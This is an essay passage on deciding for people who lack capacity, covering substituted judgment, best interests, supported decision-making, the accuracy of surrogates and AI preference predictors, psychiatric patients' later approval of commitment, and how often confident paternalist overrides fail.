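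A car crash in 1983 left Nancy Cruzan permanently unconscious, and her parents wanted to stop feeding her through a tube. She had once told a housemate that she would not want to live unless she could live at least halfway normally. In *Cruzan v. Director, Missouri Department of Health* (1990), the US Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that Missouri could require clear and convincing evidence of her wishes, the same standard as for psychiatric commitment. The majority reasoned that a court could later correct a mistaken decision to keep feeding her, but not a mistaken decision to stop. Justice William Brennan dissented, arguing that keeping someone alive against her wishes also does irreversible harm. More friends then came forward with similar memories, a Missouri judge found the evidence sufficient, and Cruzan died that December.

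### Best interests and supported decisions

Substituted judgment makes little sense for someone who has never been able to form a view. In 1977 the highest court in Massachusetts applied it anyway to Joseph Saikewicz, a 67-year-old man with leukaemia and the mental age of a toddler. The court asked what he would choose if he were competent but took his incompetence into account, though it is hard to see what evidence could have answered that.

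The usual alternative is to decide in the person's best interests. England and Wales do this for every adult who lacks capacity. The *Mental Capacity Act 2005* does not define "best interests" because, according to its official notes, it covers such a wide range of decisions. Section 4 instead gives decision-makers a checklist. They must consider whether the person is likely to regain capacity, involve the person as far as they can, and consult family and carers where practicable. They must also consider the person's past and present wishes, feelings, beliefs and values.

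An incapacitated person's wishes can therefore still prevail. In *Wye Valley NHS Trust v B* (2015), doctors wanted to amputate the infected foot of a 73-year-old man with a long-standing mental illness, who would probably die without the operation. The judge, Peter Jackson, agreed that the man lacked the capacity to decide. But Jackson met him, found that he had firmly and consistently opposed the operation, and refused to authorise it.

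Supported decision-making means helping a person make and communicate their own decision instead of deciding for them. A supporter might explain a choice in simpler words, wait for the time of day when the person thinks most clearly, or interpret the person's gestures for a doctor who does not know them. *It changes your mind*, a paper on dementia, places supported decision-making in the middle of a spectrum between deciding entirely alone and having a surrogate decide.

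### One patient, three answers

Suppose Ruth, a retired teacher of 84, has dementia and catches pneumonia. Before her illness she often told her daughter that she would not want doctors to prolong her life once she could no longer recognise her family, but she never wrote this down. She no longer recognises her daughter, but she still enjoys music, meals and the garden. Strange places frighten her. Her doctor can send her to hospital for antibiotics through a drip, treat her at home with antibiotic tablets, which are less likely to work, or keep her comfortable without antibiotics.

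Under substituted judgment, Ruth's daughter would probably refuse the antibiotics, because Ruth was clear about this when she was well. A doctor applying the best-interests standard would weigh those remarks against Ruth's evident pleasure in life and the good chance of a cure, and might well send her to hospital. A supporter would sit with Ruth and explain, in short sentences, that she is ill and that medicine could help. If Ruth says she wants the medicine and to stay at home, she would be given antibiotic tablets there.

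The philosopher Ronald Dworkin argued in *Life's Dominion* (1993) that the earlier Ruth's wishes should prevail, since she could judge what kind of ending suited her life as a whole. The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser replied in 1995 that the present Ruth has interests too, and that the earlier Ruth may have misjudged what dementia would be like.

There seems to be no neutral way to settle this, because Ruth has never been the fully informed person whose preferences philosophers would like to consult. She had not lived with dementia when she could reason about it, and now that she has it, she can reason much less.

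The answer would have been different if Ruth had signed a witnessed document refusing antibiotics in these circumstances, even at the risk of her life. English law would generally bind her doctors to follow it. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* (Funer and Hempeler, 2026) explains why such an advance directive should outrank even an accurate guess. The directive is better evidence than an inference, and it is also an act of self-determination, much as signing a contract does more than reveal what the signer would like.

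### How accurate are substitutes?

Few people leave such documents, so relatives usually have to guess. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2006) combined 16 studies in which researchers asked patients which treatments they would want in hypothetical illnesses, then asked each patient's surrogate to predict the answers. Across 151 scenarios, 2,595 patient-surrogate pairs and nearly 20,000 paired answers, surrogates predicted correctly 68 percent of the time.

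That is less impressive than it sounds, because a coin toss would be right half the time on a yes-or-no question. If 70 percent of patients would refuse a treatment, someone who predicted refusal for every patient would be right 70 percent of the time without knowing any of them.

Surrogates chosen by patients predicted their wishes no better than next of kin assigned by law. Discussing those wishes beforehand did not improve predictions overall, although it did in some individual studies. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* lists a 1994 study of 50 pairs in which earlier discussion was associated with much better predictions, and a 1997 study in which surrogates did better after listening to the patient talk about values with a researcher. A focused conversation may help more than a general one.

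Surrogates' own views also influence their decisions. Psychiatric News' *Personal Values Affect Decisions About Life-Sustaining Care for Older Patients* (2026) describes an experiment in which nearly 6,000 people advised the surrogates of imaginary 85-year-old patients. People who would want life-sustaining treatment themselves were more likely to recommend it. Even when the patient had left a directive asking for such treatment, respondents were 18.6 percentage points less likely to recommend it if the patient had dementia. *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate* cites a study in which 78 percent of surrogates focused more on the patient's well-being than on the patient's preferences.

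Patients' wishes also move. Prince, Wilkinson and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and medical futility*, cite research suggesting that only about 70 percent of patients' preferences for end-of-life care stay stable over time. Suppose a surrogate is right about a patient's present wish 68 percent of the time, and 30 percent of patients later switch between accepting and refusing, whatever the surrogate guessed. The chance that the guess matches the later wish is then:

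0.68 × 0.70 + 0.32 × 0.30 = 0.57

The second term covers patients who change their minds and come to agree with a guess that was originally wrong. Real surrogates may do better than this if they notice the change, but changes of mind also affect advance directives, which can be many years old.

Despite these errors, patients may still want their family to decide. Christina Puchalski and colleagues reported in 2000 that more than 70 percent of patients in two American hospital studies wanted their family and doctor to make decisions about resuscitation rather than follow the patients' own stated preferences. For these patients, letting a relative decide respects an expressed wish even if the relative guesses wrong.

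### Should anyone decide for someone else?

The UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, adopted in 2006, challenges the whole arrangement. Article 12 recognises that disabled people have legal capacity "on an equal basis with others", and obliges governments to provide the support they need to use it. In *General comment No. 1* (2014), the committee that monitors the convention concluded that governments must replace substitute decision-making with supported decision-making. Its broad definition of substitute decision-making includes systems that remove a person's legal capacity for even a single decision. The committee also rejects basing decisions on a person's objective best interests. If serious efforts fail to establish what someone wants, it says, others should act on the "best interpretation" of the person's will and preferences.

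The obvious objection is that some people cannot decide even with help. No supporter could have helped Karen Quinlan choose. Interpreting her will from what she had said and valued would have been the same as substituted judgment, and in Joseph Saikewicz's case there was very little to interpret. A person's will and preferences can also conflict, as when someone in a manic episode gives away savings they will need. Melvyn Freeman and colleagues argued in *The Lancet Psychiatry* in 2015 that a complete ban on involuntary treatment would damage other rights, including the right to health.

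The committee's supporters reply that guardianship took decisions away from millions of people who could have made them with help, and that the rule for everyone should not be based on rare cases. This is a good argument against full guardianship, which removes all of a person's decisions, but it does not resolve what to do in the rare cases. The committee has not softened its position, and in findings collected by the International Disability Alliance (2025), it criticised Finland for the large number of disabled people still under guardianship.

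Three countries have gone further than most. Peru gave disabled adults full legal capacity in 2018 and let them appoint supporters before a notary or judge, though it kept an exception for people in a coma who had not appointed a supporter. Colombia abolished its form of guardianship in 2019, limited support arrangements to five years at a time, and told judges to review existing cases. Spain ended full guardianship for adults in 2021. Spanish judges can still appoint a *curador*, or legal assistant, and in exceptional cases let the *curador* decide on the adult's behalf.

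Days after Spain's law took effect, the country's Supreme Court ruled on the case of a man with a hoarding disorder who had filled his home with rubbish and refused all help. The court appointed the regional government to assist him and allowed it to have the home cleaned against his wishes, reasoning that his disorder stopped him from seeing that he needed help. The decision may have been right, but it overrode him even though the law was meant to respect his will.

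There is little evidence on whether these reforms have improved people's lives. Legal scholars have mostly studied statutes and judgments, which cannot show whether disabled people now have more control over their money or homes. Trials of a related form of support are more informative. In these trials, people with psychosis or bipolar disorder planned with staff, while well, how to handle a future crisis. Emma Molyneaux and colleagues combined the trials in 2019 and found that such planning reduced compulsory hospital admissions by about a quarter.

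### Can software predict what a patient would want?

If relatives guess wrong a third of the time, a statistical model might do better. In 2014 the bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed asking large numbers of people which treatments they would want, then using traits such as age, education and religion to predict an incapacitated patient's wishes. Lord Eldon had reasoned similarly about rich men, though without survey data. Funer and Hempeler report that Rid and Wendler thought the prediction could start a discussion, serve as a default unless the surrogate objected, or serve as a strong default that the surrogate could displace only with compelling reasons.

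*Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?* (Refolo, Sacchini and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey of 1,169 people in which 79 percent supported using a predictor if a car accident left them incapacitated. In *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, 21 of 26 experienced surrogates also supported using one, but wanted surrogates to control how it was used.

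*Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) describes the first such predictor built with machine learning. Its developers used survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland to predict whether each would want resuscitation if their heart stopped. They repeatedly trained the models on data from four fifths of the people and tested them on the rest. The best model was right 70.6 percent of the time, and all three versions were more accurate than the participants' own partners. The result is useful, but it concerns only one question, and the accuracy is close to what surrogates achieved in the 2006 review.

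Critics of the 2014 proposal objected that a prediction from age and religion does not respect a patient as an individual. Brian Earp and colleagues responded in 2024 by proposing a personalised predictor. Developers would further train a large language model on the patient's emails, posts and medical records, and doctors could then ask this "digital psychological twin" about treatments.

In *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, Marchegiani (2026) argues against this tool using the case of Alice, who is unconscious after a car crash and will be paralysed if she survives. If Alice recently told a friend that she could imagine nothing worse than being paralysed and "hooked to a machine", her family can read the message themselves, so the model is unnecessary. It also loses context, such as whether she was joking. If Alice never wrote anything relevant, the model will still answer, but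 it will rely on patterns in other people's writing, and her family may mistake the answer for hers.

Mixed evidence is more common and, in Marchegiani's view, more dangerous. Suppose Alice spent most of her life in a church that considered withdrawing life support a sin, but had recently told one friend she had doubts. A model trained on all her writing would tend to repeat the view she had expressed most often. Marchegiani would instead have software search for relevant statements for and against treatment and show them word for word, with dates and sources. She admits that this could reveal things Alice never meant her family to see, such as an affair.

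A month earlier, the proposal's defenders had answered previous critics on several of the same points in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2026). They argue that critics should compare the tool with real surrogates, who also misremember and project their own wishes onto patients. They add that decades of campaigns have failed to get most people to write advance directives. They say developers can adjust how strongly a model reflects the patient's own writing, and the model could cite evidence for its answer, such as an old email about a friend's father who had a stroke. They also point to AI models of healthy people that reproduced those people's survey answers fairly accurately, though Marchegiani objects that those models had a full interview to consult.

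Her dilemma is convincing where the evidence is either decisive or absent. But many people leave no statement about ventilators, though they do leave many weaker clues about their attitudes to independence, risk or religion. A model might combine these clues better than an exhausted relative reading a list of quotations. Researchers could test this by giving some surrogates the quotations, some the model's prediction and some neither, then comparing their accuracy.

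More troublingly, the defenders concede that the tool should identify treatment that fits the patient's deeper values, even where the patient would have chosen differently out of irrational fear, for instance by refusing a drip because of a phobia of needles. Researchers can check a predicted choice against what a competent person says, but they have no comparable way to check the kind of claim Berlin warned about, that the person's choice would not have reflected their real values.

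Nobody has yet reported testing a predictor on real treatment decisions for incapacitated patients. Refolo and colleagues found no working clinical prototype in 2025, the Swiss model used survey answers, and Earp and colleagues had not finished or formally tested their own prototype by April 2026. Such a test would also be difficult, because a patient who dies cannot say whether the prediction was right, and one who recovers may have changed. The defenders suggest testing predictions on competent people, including some who are about to lose capacity.

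### Proof, limits and review

English law presumes that adults can make their own decisions, and anyone who wants to decide for an adult must have grounds to believe that the adult cannot. In court, whoever disputes a person's capacity must show that an impairment of the mind or brain probably leaves them unable to understand, retain or weigh the relevant information, or to communicate a decision. An unwise choice is not enough to prove this. A guardian therefore may not treat refusal itself as proof of defective judgement, as Soviet officials did with peasants. In practice, though, doctors have little reason to question the capacity of a patient who agrees with them.

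The finding also applies to only one decision at a time. Compassion in Dying's *Making decisions in someone's best interests* gives the example of a person with advanced dementia who can choose what to eat but cannot decide whether to refuse resuscitation. Whoever decides for the person must still consider whether a less restrictive option would achieve the same purpose. Colonial and revolutionary governments did none of this. They declared whole populations unfit to make almost any public decision, and set no end date.

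Article 12 requires regular review by an independent authority, and Spanish courts must normally review each measure within three years. But such checks work only if someone carries them out, and in England many are late. Hospitals and care homes there must seek authorisation when the care of someone who lacks capacity amounts to detention. They made more than 330,000 applications in the year to March 2024, and councils completed only about a fifth of them within the legal limit of 21 days.

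A right to appeal also does little to protect people who do not know they have it. In 2008, a California court placed the singer Britney Spears under a conservatorship, the state's form of adult guardianship. Her father and others controlled her money and personal affairs for 13 years, during which she released albums and performed for four years in Las Vegas. In June 2021 she told the judge she had not known that she could ask the court to end the conservatorship. The court ended it that November.

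## Did people who were overridden later approve?

Guardians try to work out beforehand what a person would want, but many psychiatric patients recover and can be asked afterwards whether their doctors were right. In 1975 the American psychiatrist Alan Stone based his "thank you" theory of involuntary commitment on that question. According to Peele's (1976) review of Stone's book, both titled *Mental Health and Law*, the question is whether a former patient, once rational again, would thank the doctors for confining and treating him against his will.

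Stone wrote as courts were beginning to restrict commitment to dangerous people. He doubted that psychiatrists could predict danger, and warned that a strict dangerousness rule would free the patients hospitals could treat and confine those they could not. He preferred to leave dangerous behaviour to the criminal law. Robitscher, another reviewer, quotes Stone's alternative conditions for commitment: a serious and reliably diagnosed illness, a refusal of treatment that the patient was not competent to make, and a reasonable expectation of treatment in a decent institution. These conditions might have changed little in practice. *An empirical comparison of the Stone and dangerousness criteria for civil commitment* found that 32 of the 35 patients who met Stone's conditions also met the existing standard in Massachusetts.

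Stone also framed the test as whether a "reasonable man" with the patient's illness would give up some freedom in exchange for treatment with known results, although the theory's name suggests that the patient's later opinion decides the matter. A judge can apply this version without consulting any patient, so it has the same weakness as the informed-preference test. Asking real patients whether they endorse the override afterwards is more demanding, because their answers can show that a doctor who predicted thanks was wrong.

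### What psychiatric patients said

The largest body of evidence comes from a European project that recruited involuntary psychiatric patients between 2003 and 2005. *Use of Coercive Measures during Involuntary Psychiatric Admission and Treatment Outcomes* (McLaughlin, Giacco and Priebe, 2016) analysed its results from ten countries. Three months after admission, interviewers asked 1,353 patients to rate their admission from 0 ("entirely wrong") to 10 ("entirely right"), and 62.6 percent gave a score above 5.

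The project had recruited 2,030 patients in those countries, so a third of them never answered. The approval rate would have been 42 percent if all the missing patients had disapproved and 75 percent if they had all approved. The true figure is probably between these extremes, but fewer than half of the eligible patients had agreed to take part, and nobody knows what the others thought.

*Patients' views of involuntary hospital admission after one and three months* (Priebe, Katsakou and colleagues) found that the share of patients who approved of their admission after three months ranged from 46 to 86 percent across 11 countries in the same project. Patients tended to be more positive where the law gave them more protection, although the researchers looked for this pattern only after seeing the results. Within the ten countries, 58 percent of patients whom staff had medicated by force approved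 of their admission, compared with 65 percent of the rest.

Approval across the 11 countries rose from 55 percent in the first month to 63 percent in the third, but it may not last. Researchers in England re-interviewed 396 involuntary patients a year after admission, and only 40 percent thought their admission had been justified. In a smaller Irish study, the share who thought their admission had been necessary fell from 72 to 60 percent by a year after discharge. *Coercion in psychiatric care* (Shah and Basu, 2010) cites a review in which the share of patients who later considered their admission justified or their treatment beneficial ranged from 33 to 81 percent.

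Some of the patients who approved had never objected. Hustoft, Larsen and colleagues (2022), in *Psychiatric patients’ attitudes towards being hospitalized*, found that 30 percent of 1,232 involuntary patients in Norway told staff on arrival that they wanted to be there. Edelsohn and Hiday, in *Civil Commitment*, telephoned people in North Carolina six months after their commitment hearings. Of those they reached, 58 percent now thought commitment had been necessary, but a third remembered being willing to go at the time. They reached only 187 of the 1,226 people in their sample, and people without telephones could not take part.

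A patient's later view should carry more weight if the patient is now competent to judge. Researchers at a London hospital followed 115 patients who had lacked the capacity to decide about their treatment on admission. By discharge, or after a month, 35 had regained it, and 29 of those 35 said the doctors had made the right decisions. Among patients who still lacked capacity, 20 of the 49 who answered agreed. This is some of the best evidence for Stone's theory, but the capacity test may have helped to produce it. The test partly measures whether patients accept that what doctors tell them about their illness applies to them. Patients who still denied being ill were therefore more likely to fail it, and those who failed were excluded from the group whose opinion counted most.

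### Needing hospital and being grateful for it

A patient can believe that hospital was necessary and still resent being forced to go. Gardner and colleagues (1999), in *Patients’ Revisions of Their Beliefs About the Need for Hospitalization*, measured the two separately. They interviewed patients at hospitals in Pennsylvania and Virginia within two days of admission and again about a month after discharge. Of 64 patients who first said they did not need to be in hospital, 33 later said that they had needed it. Of 198 who first said they did need it, only 9 later said they had not. But some of the 64 had entered voluntarily, and of those whom doctors had committed, 61 percent still thought hospital had been unnecessary.

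At the second interview, the patients reported as much coercion as before and no fairer treatment, and they felt no better about having been admitted. Gardner and colleagues found little sign of gratitude. The lack of improvement in these answers also makes it less likely that recovered patients were simply looking back on everything more cheerfully.

Interviews elsewhere found the same split. In *Experiences of coercion amongst involuntary mental health care users in KwaZulu-Natal*, two thirds of South African patients recognised at discharge that they had needed hospital, but little more than a third were pleased to have been admitted. *A qualitative meta-synthesis of service users’ and carers’ experiences of assessment* (Bartl, Stuart and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 24 studies and found many accounts of trauma and lost self-worth, and fewer of relief. It quotes someone who told a review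 of English law that they could see why they had needed to be detained, but not "why it was such a needlessly unpleasant experience".

Some patients also accept that they needed treatment but doubt that anyone had to force them. Katsakou and colleagues asked patients why they thought their admission had been right or wrong. Those with mixed feelings said that the hospital had prevented further harm, but that a shorter voluntary stay or help in the community might have been enough. Asking whether admission was "right" does not separate approval of treatment from approval of force, so some of the patients who approved in the European figures probably approved of getting help rather than of being forced.

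The philosopher Alan Wertheimer, whom Gardner and colleagues quote, thought later approval could not cancel a patient's earlier refusal. But he thought that if a reasonable number of patients came to approve, doctors might have been right not to give the refusal too much weight. That leaves open how many are enough, and what doctors owe to the patients who never approve. Doctors cannot easily avoid committing those patients, because age, sex and severity of illness did not predict who would change their mind. Whether patients thought they were ill was some guide, since only 8 of the 23 who denied it later decided that they had needed hospital.

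### Laws that people got used to

Pollsters can more easily track opinions of a public health or traffic law, because they can survey the whole population before and after it takes effect. Ireland banned smoking in pubs, restaurants and other indoor workplaces in March 2004. Geoffrey Fong and colleagues (2006) surveyed smokers shortly before the ban and about nine months after it began. Support for a total ban in pubs rose from 13 to 46 percent among Irish smokers, much more than among smokers in the United Kingdom, which had no such ban yet. As with the patients, approval depended heavily on the question, and 83 percent of the Irish smokers called the law as a whole good or very good.

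Stockholm charged drivers to enter or leave the inner city during a trial from January to July 2006. About a third of residents had supported the charge just before it began. Traffic across the boundary fell by about a fifth, and in a referendum that September, 53 percent of the city's voters favoured keeping the charge. Support later reached about 70 percent. Several neighbouring municipalities held their own votes, and most voters there opposed it. Many of them had to pay to drive into the city but did not live on the streets where traffic had fallen.

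People did not always come to approve of a law after living under it, at least not quickly. Massachusetts's seat-belt law took effect in January 1986, and voters repealed it that November. The legislature passed another in 1994, and this time voters kept it. By 2003 nearly nine in ten Americans said in a federal survey that they favoured seat-belt laws, although many of them had grown up wearing belts and had never opposed the laws.

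Only the seat-belt laws were mainly for the good of the people they compelled. Smoking bans protect bar staff, and a congestion charge stops drivers from delaying one another. But all three cases show that opposition to a new rule is often a poor guide to what people will think after living with it. Some of the change is probably learning, as people discover that pubs stay open or that belts are not so uncomfortable, and some is habit. Maria Börjesson, Jonas Eliasson and Carl Hamilton surveyed people in Gothenburg before and after the city introduced a congestion charge in 2013. They concluded in 2016 that much of the rise in support came from a general preference for the status quo. If so, people might have come to like the absence of a charge just as much.

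### Grateful for a programme that did not work

People can also be sincerely grateful for help that did not benefit them. In 1935 the physician Richard Cabot founded the Cambridge-Somerville Youth Study to find out whether steady friendship from an adult could keep boys out of crime. The study did not force families to accept help, so it was not an override, but it tested whether people's gratitude is good evidence that they benefited.

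Staff in two Massachusetts cities matched boys in pairs by age, background and apparent risk of delinquency, then tossed a coin to decide which boy in each pair would get a counsellor. They included well-behaved boys as well as troublesome ones. McCord and McCord (1959), in *A Follow-up Report on the Cambridge-Somerville Youth Study*, report that 325 boys originally had counsellors and 325 did not. The study later dropped some pairs, partly because the war left it short of counsellors, and 506 boys remained. Northeastern University dates the programme from June 1939 to December 1945 and calls it the first randomised trial of a way to prevent juvenile crime.

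The counsellors worked with each boy for about five years on average. They visited his home, typically twice a month, advised his parents, and arranged tutoring, medical care and summer camps. Evaluations in 1948 and the late 1950s found no effect on crime. In 1975, when the boys were middle-aged, the criminologist Joan McCord began tracing them again, and she eventually found records for 494 of them.

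Two thirds of the men who answered McCord's questions about the programme said that it had helped them, but their records showed no benefit. Men who had been given counsellors were about as likely as the others to have committed a crime, and significantly more likely to have committed at least two. They were also more likely to show signs of alcoholism or serious mental illness, and those who had died tended to have died younger. McCord suggested that the boys might have come to depend on outside help, or to expect more from life than they later got. She later found that the harm was concentrated among boys the programme had sent to summer camp more than once, perhaps because they encouraged one another to misbehave there.

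Later researchers have questioned how much harm the programme did. When McCord could not find one member of a pair, she did not always remove the other, which weakened the matching. In 2019, when most of the men had died, Brandon Welsh and colleagues reported that those with counsellors had lived about as long as those without. That study looked only at age and cause of death, as Northeastern University notes, so it could not show whether the programme had increased crime. But none of the follow-ups found the benefit that most of the men reported. If the programme helped some of them, it probably harmed about as many others.

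The men could not have noticed this, because each knew only his life with a counsellor. If that life went badly, he could suppose it would have gone worse without one. A former psychiatric patient who says that hospital saved him is also guessing how his life would have gone otherwise.

### Should later approval count?

The people an override harmed most are often the least able to say later whether they approve. If commitment raises some patients' risk of dying by suicide or overdose, as it may have done in Allegheny County, a survey of survivors will overstate approval. Researchers also lose touch with some surviving patients, who may be doing badly or want nothing more to do with hospitals.

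People who say they approve of having been overridden may have adapted to it. Amartya Sen later cited a survey taken near Calcutta in 1944, the year after a famine in Bengal. Nearly half of the widowers called their health poor or indifferent, but only 2.5 percent of the widows did, although widows were among the most deprived people in the region. Sen thought the widows had learned to expect little. A driver who has stopped noticing a seat belt and a widow who has stopped complaining might both tell an interviewer that they are content, but the driver has lost almost nothing by wearing the belt, while the widow may be as ill as before.

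Overriding people can also itself make them approve, as re-education camps aim to do, but the pressure can be much milder. In the ten-country study, 152 of the patients who rated their admission were still in hospital at the time, and some may have thought that agreeing would help them get out.

There are still good reasons to ask people whether they approve of having been overridden. Patients know better than their doctors what an override was like and how it affected their work and home life. People also do not always approve afterwards. Approval fell after forced medication, and Massachusetts voters repealed a law after living with it for ten months. If 60 percent of English patients do not think, a year later, that their admission was justified, doctors there cannot defend commitment by saying that patients will thank them.

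A fair test would record what people wanted beforehand, so that patients who were willing all along aren't counted as having changed their minds. It would follow up with everyone and report how much any missing answers could change the result. Somebody with no power over the patients would question them after the override had ended, and would ask about the help and the force separately. The Cambridge-Somerville study shows that a comparison group is also needed. Researchers could ask the patients of strict and lenient physicians in Allegheny County how well the crisis had been handled, and compare their answers with what happened to each group.

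In North Carolina, 61 percent of the people Edelsohn and Hiday reached said they would want doctors to commit them if they became sick and dangerous in future. A patient who says this while well can put it in a crisis plan, so that the next commitment follows the patient's stated wish.

Among public policies, Stockholm's congestion charge came closest to a fair test of whether people later approved. The city switched the charge off at the end of July 2006, seven weeks before the referendum, so voters had lived both with and without it. They voted in secret, and the charge would return only if politicians acted to bring it back, which they did the following year. Few governments that overrode people for their own good have let the policy lapse before asking whether people wanted it.

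## How often did confident overrides go wrong?

Nobody has a complete list of overrides, so nobody can say what share of them went wrong. People who argue about paternalism usually rely on examples. Critics cite Soviet collectivisation, the Great Leap Forward and lobotomy, and defenders cite vaccines, seat belts and Singapore. Neither set shows how likely the next confident override is to go wrong. Estimating that requires a base rate, the share of cases in a reference class (a set of comparable past cases) that had a given outcome.

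To work out a base rate, a researcher must first decide which past cases are comparable. Tanzania's villagization could count as a forced resettlement, a farming reform, a project of a one-party state or the policy of a popular independence leader. These classes probably have different failure rates, so an official defending a similar scheme can make it look more likely to succeed by choosing a favorable class. A narrow class contains cases more like the new one, but fewer of them. The class must also be defined by features that people could have seen in advance. "Badly planned resettlements" doesn't meet this test, because planners usually learn that a plan was bad only when it fails.

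The researcher also needs a rule for what counts as a failure, since a policy such as Denmark's IUD campaign in Greenland can meet its target and still violate people's rights. The failure rate also depends on whether the researcher counts people or policies. Seat-belt and vaccination laws dominate a count of people overridden, because they have bound hundreds of millions, mostly with little burden, while a count of policies gives one that caused a famine the same weight as a helmet law.

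Finally, the researcher has to count all the cases in the class, including the ones that nobody found interesting enough to write about.

### Which cases people remember

Selection bias arises when the recorded cases are not typical of all cases. Suppose that a share f of all overrides failed. Let a be the chance that a failure enters the record, for example through a book or a public inquiry, and b the chance that a success does. Then:

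recorded failure share = fa / (fa + (1 − f)b)

The historical record is weak evidence of how often overrides failed unless we can estimate how likely people were to remember failures and successes. If 50 of 100 overrides failed, and people remember 40 of the failures but only 10 of the successes, then 80 percent of the cases they remember are failures. If people were instead four times as likely to remember a success as a failure, a record with 80 percent failures would mean that about 94 percent of overrides had failed.

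Failures often leave more evidence than successes. Canada's residential schools led to a national commission, while governments rarely hold inquiries into safety rules that work. But officials can also present failures as successes, as Danish politicians did for years with the IUD campaign.

People seem to give too much weight to autocrats' successes. *Benevolent Autocrats* (Easterly, 2011) sorted 102 developing countries by political system and by growth in income per person from 1960 to 2008. Of the 89 autocracies, nine were big successes, with growth above 4 percent a year, and ten were big failures, with average income shrinking by more than half a percent a year. Of the 13 democracies, one was a big success and none was a big failure. Because nine of the ten big successes were autocracies, people who look only at successes may credit autocracy for the growth. A commission sponsored by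 the World Bank did something similar in 2008, when it studied fast-growing countries and concluded that such growth "requires strong political leadership".

Press coverage encourages the same mistake. Easterly found that the New York Times published about four times as many articles on a typical successful autocracy as on a typical failed one. A reader who judged by the amount of coverage would count the nine successes as if there were about 37, and would conclude that about a fifth of these extreme cases had gone badly, when more than half had. The imbalance was smaller in two academic journals on development, but still more than two to one.

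Knowing how a case ended also changes how people judge it. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people an account of a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and told different groups different endings. People tended to think the account pointed to the ending they were given, even when he asked them to answer as if they did not know it. This hindsight bias makes people who overrode others in the past look more foolish than they were. Someone who thinks any sensible doctor would have rejected lobotomy may leave it out when estimating how often new treatments fail, even though the man who introduced it won a Nobel Prize for it. Documents written before the outcome was known are the best evidence of how confident people were and what their critics said.

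### Autocrats and economic growth

A few researchers have tried to count every case of a given kind. Rizio and Skali (2020), in *How often do dictators have positive economic effects?*, examined 661 autocrats in 133 countries between 1858 and 2010. They compared average growth in income per person during each autocrat's years in power with the average for all countries and years, and tested whether the gap was larger than chance would usually produce. If rulers made no difference, about 2.5 percent of autocrats would look unusually good by chance and another 2.5 percent unusually bad.

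In fact, 3.3 percent of autocrats (about 22) looked unusually good and 6.8 percent (about 45) looked unusually bad, where chance alone would produce about 2.5 percent (17) of each. Only the excess of bad autocrats is too large to attribute to luck. Rizio and Skali repeated the calculation in many ways, such as by leaving out short-lived rulers, allowing nine years for a ruler's policies to take effect, or looking at employment instead of growth. Good autocrats were not significantly more common than chance would predict in any of 68 versions, while bad ones were in nearly all of them.

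The other 90 percent of autocrats may also have affected growth, but growth swings so much from year to year that a ruler's contribution is hard to see. Suppose a country's growth typically varies by 5 percentage points around its trend. Over the roughly nine years that an average autocrat stays in power, luck alone can easily move average growth by 3 points a year, so the effect of a ruler who added 2 points a year would usually be missed.

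In *Leader Value Added*, Easterly and Pennings (2020) call average growth in office "largely useless" for measuring a leader's contribution, because it also reflects luck and the country's own characteristics. After adjusting for each country's growth under its other leaders, they could distinguish the effects of only about 45 of 650 leaders from zero. Autocrats were not overrepresented among the 45. In earlier work, they found that less famous leaders regularly outranked the celebrated "benevolent autocrats", and that the rankings often changed when they used a different set of growth figures.

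This criticism weakens Rizio and Skali's result too, because someone who takes over a country that has always grown slowly can look like a bad ruler. They tried to address this by comparing growth just before and just after each of the unusually good or bad autocrats took power. Growth fell when the bad ones arrived but did not rise significantly when the good ones did, so they concluded that the good ones had mostly benefited from growth that was already under way. That conclusion is less certain than it sounds, because they estimated that growth rose by about 3 or 4 percentage points a year under the good ones, but from so few cases that the true change could have been zero or far larger.

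Autocrats are also a poor proxy for paternalists. All had some power to override people, but some, such as Mobutu Sese Seko in Zaire, used it largely to enrich themselves. The count combines constrained and personal autocracies, and growth is only one part of people's good. Still, the count weakens a common defence of overriding whole populations, that rulers who can ignore voters tend to make them richer.

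### Doctors who tested their own habits

Doctors are a better stand-in because they usually mean to help and are unlikely to use a treatment every day unless they are fairly confident in it. *A decade of reversal* (Prasad, Vandross and colleagues, 2013) reviewed all the original articles that a leading medical journal published over ten years and found 363 that tested a practice doctors already used. In 146 of these (40 percent), the practice was no better than a lesser treatment, a result the paper calls a medical reversal. In 138 (38 percent), the practice was better. The rest were inconclusive.

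Later counts produced lower rates. Herrera-Perez, Haslam and colleagues (2019), in *A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals*, found 396 reversals among 3,017 trials published up to 2017. They report a rate of 13 percent, but that includes 1,373 trials of new practices, which doctors had not yet adopted and so could not reverse. Among the 1,644 trials of established practices, the rate was 24 percent. The rate was lower still in cancer medicine, where *The frequency of medical reversals in a cross-sectional analysis* counts 64 reversals (13 percent) among 495 trials of established practices between 2009 and 2018.

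One of the reversals that Herrera-Perez and colleagues describe concerned long compression stockings, which guidelines recommended for stroke patients to prevent blood clots in their legs. In a trial of about 2,500 patients, 10 percent of those with stockings developed clots, compared with 10.5 percent of those without. Five percent of the patients with stockings had side effects, compared with 1 percent of the others.

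Researchers do not choose at random which practices to test. They have little reason to test treatments that plainly work, such as setting broken legs, and journals may prefer results that overturn what doctors believe. Both biases would make reversals look more common than they are. But companies have little reason to pay for a trial that might discredit a product they sell. Industry alone funded only 9 percent of the trials that Herrera-Perez and colleagues classed as reversals, so some useless treatments may have gone untested.

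Most patients who received these treatments had presumably agreed to them, so few of these cases were overrides. The reversal rates measure how often doctors were wrong about what would help, and every medical override relies on that judgment. A reversal often means that a treatment was useless rather than harmful. That may be a minor disappointment for a willing patient, but imposing a useless treatment is always a failure, because the patient loses the freedom to refuse it and gains nothing.

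### Social programmes under test

Social programmes have a worse record than established medical treatments. Straight Talk on Evidence, a website about programme evaluation, lists 13 large randomised trials in which the US government tested an entire programme created by Congress. They included Head Start, which provides preschool for poor children, and Job Corps, which trains disadvantaged young people. In 11 of the trials, participants were little or no better off than the comparison group. The clearest success was a residential course for high-school dropouts, which raised their earnings by about 20 percent three years later.

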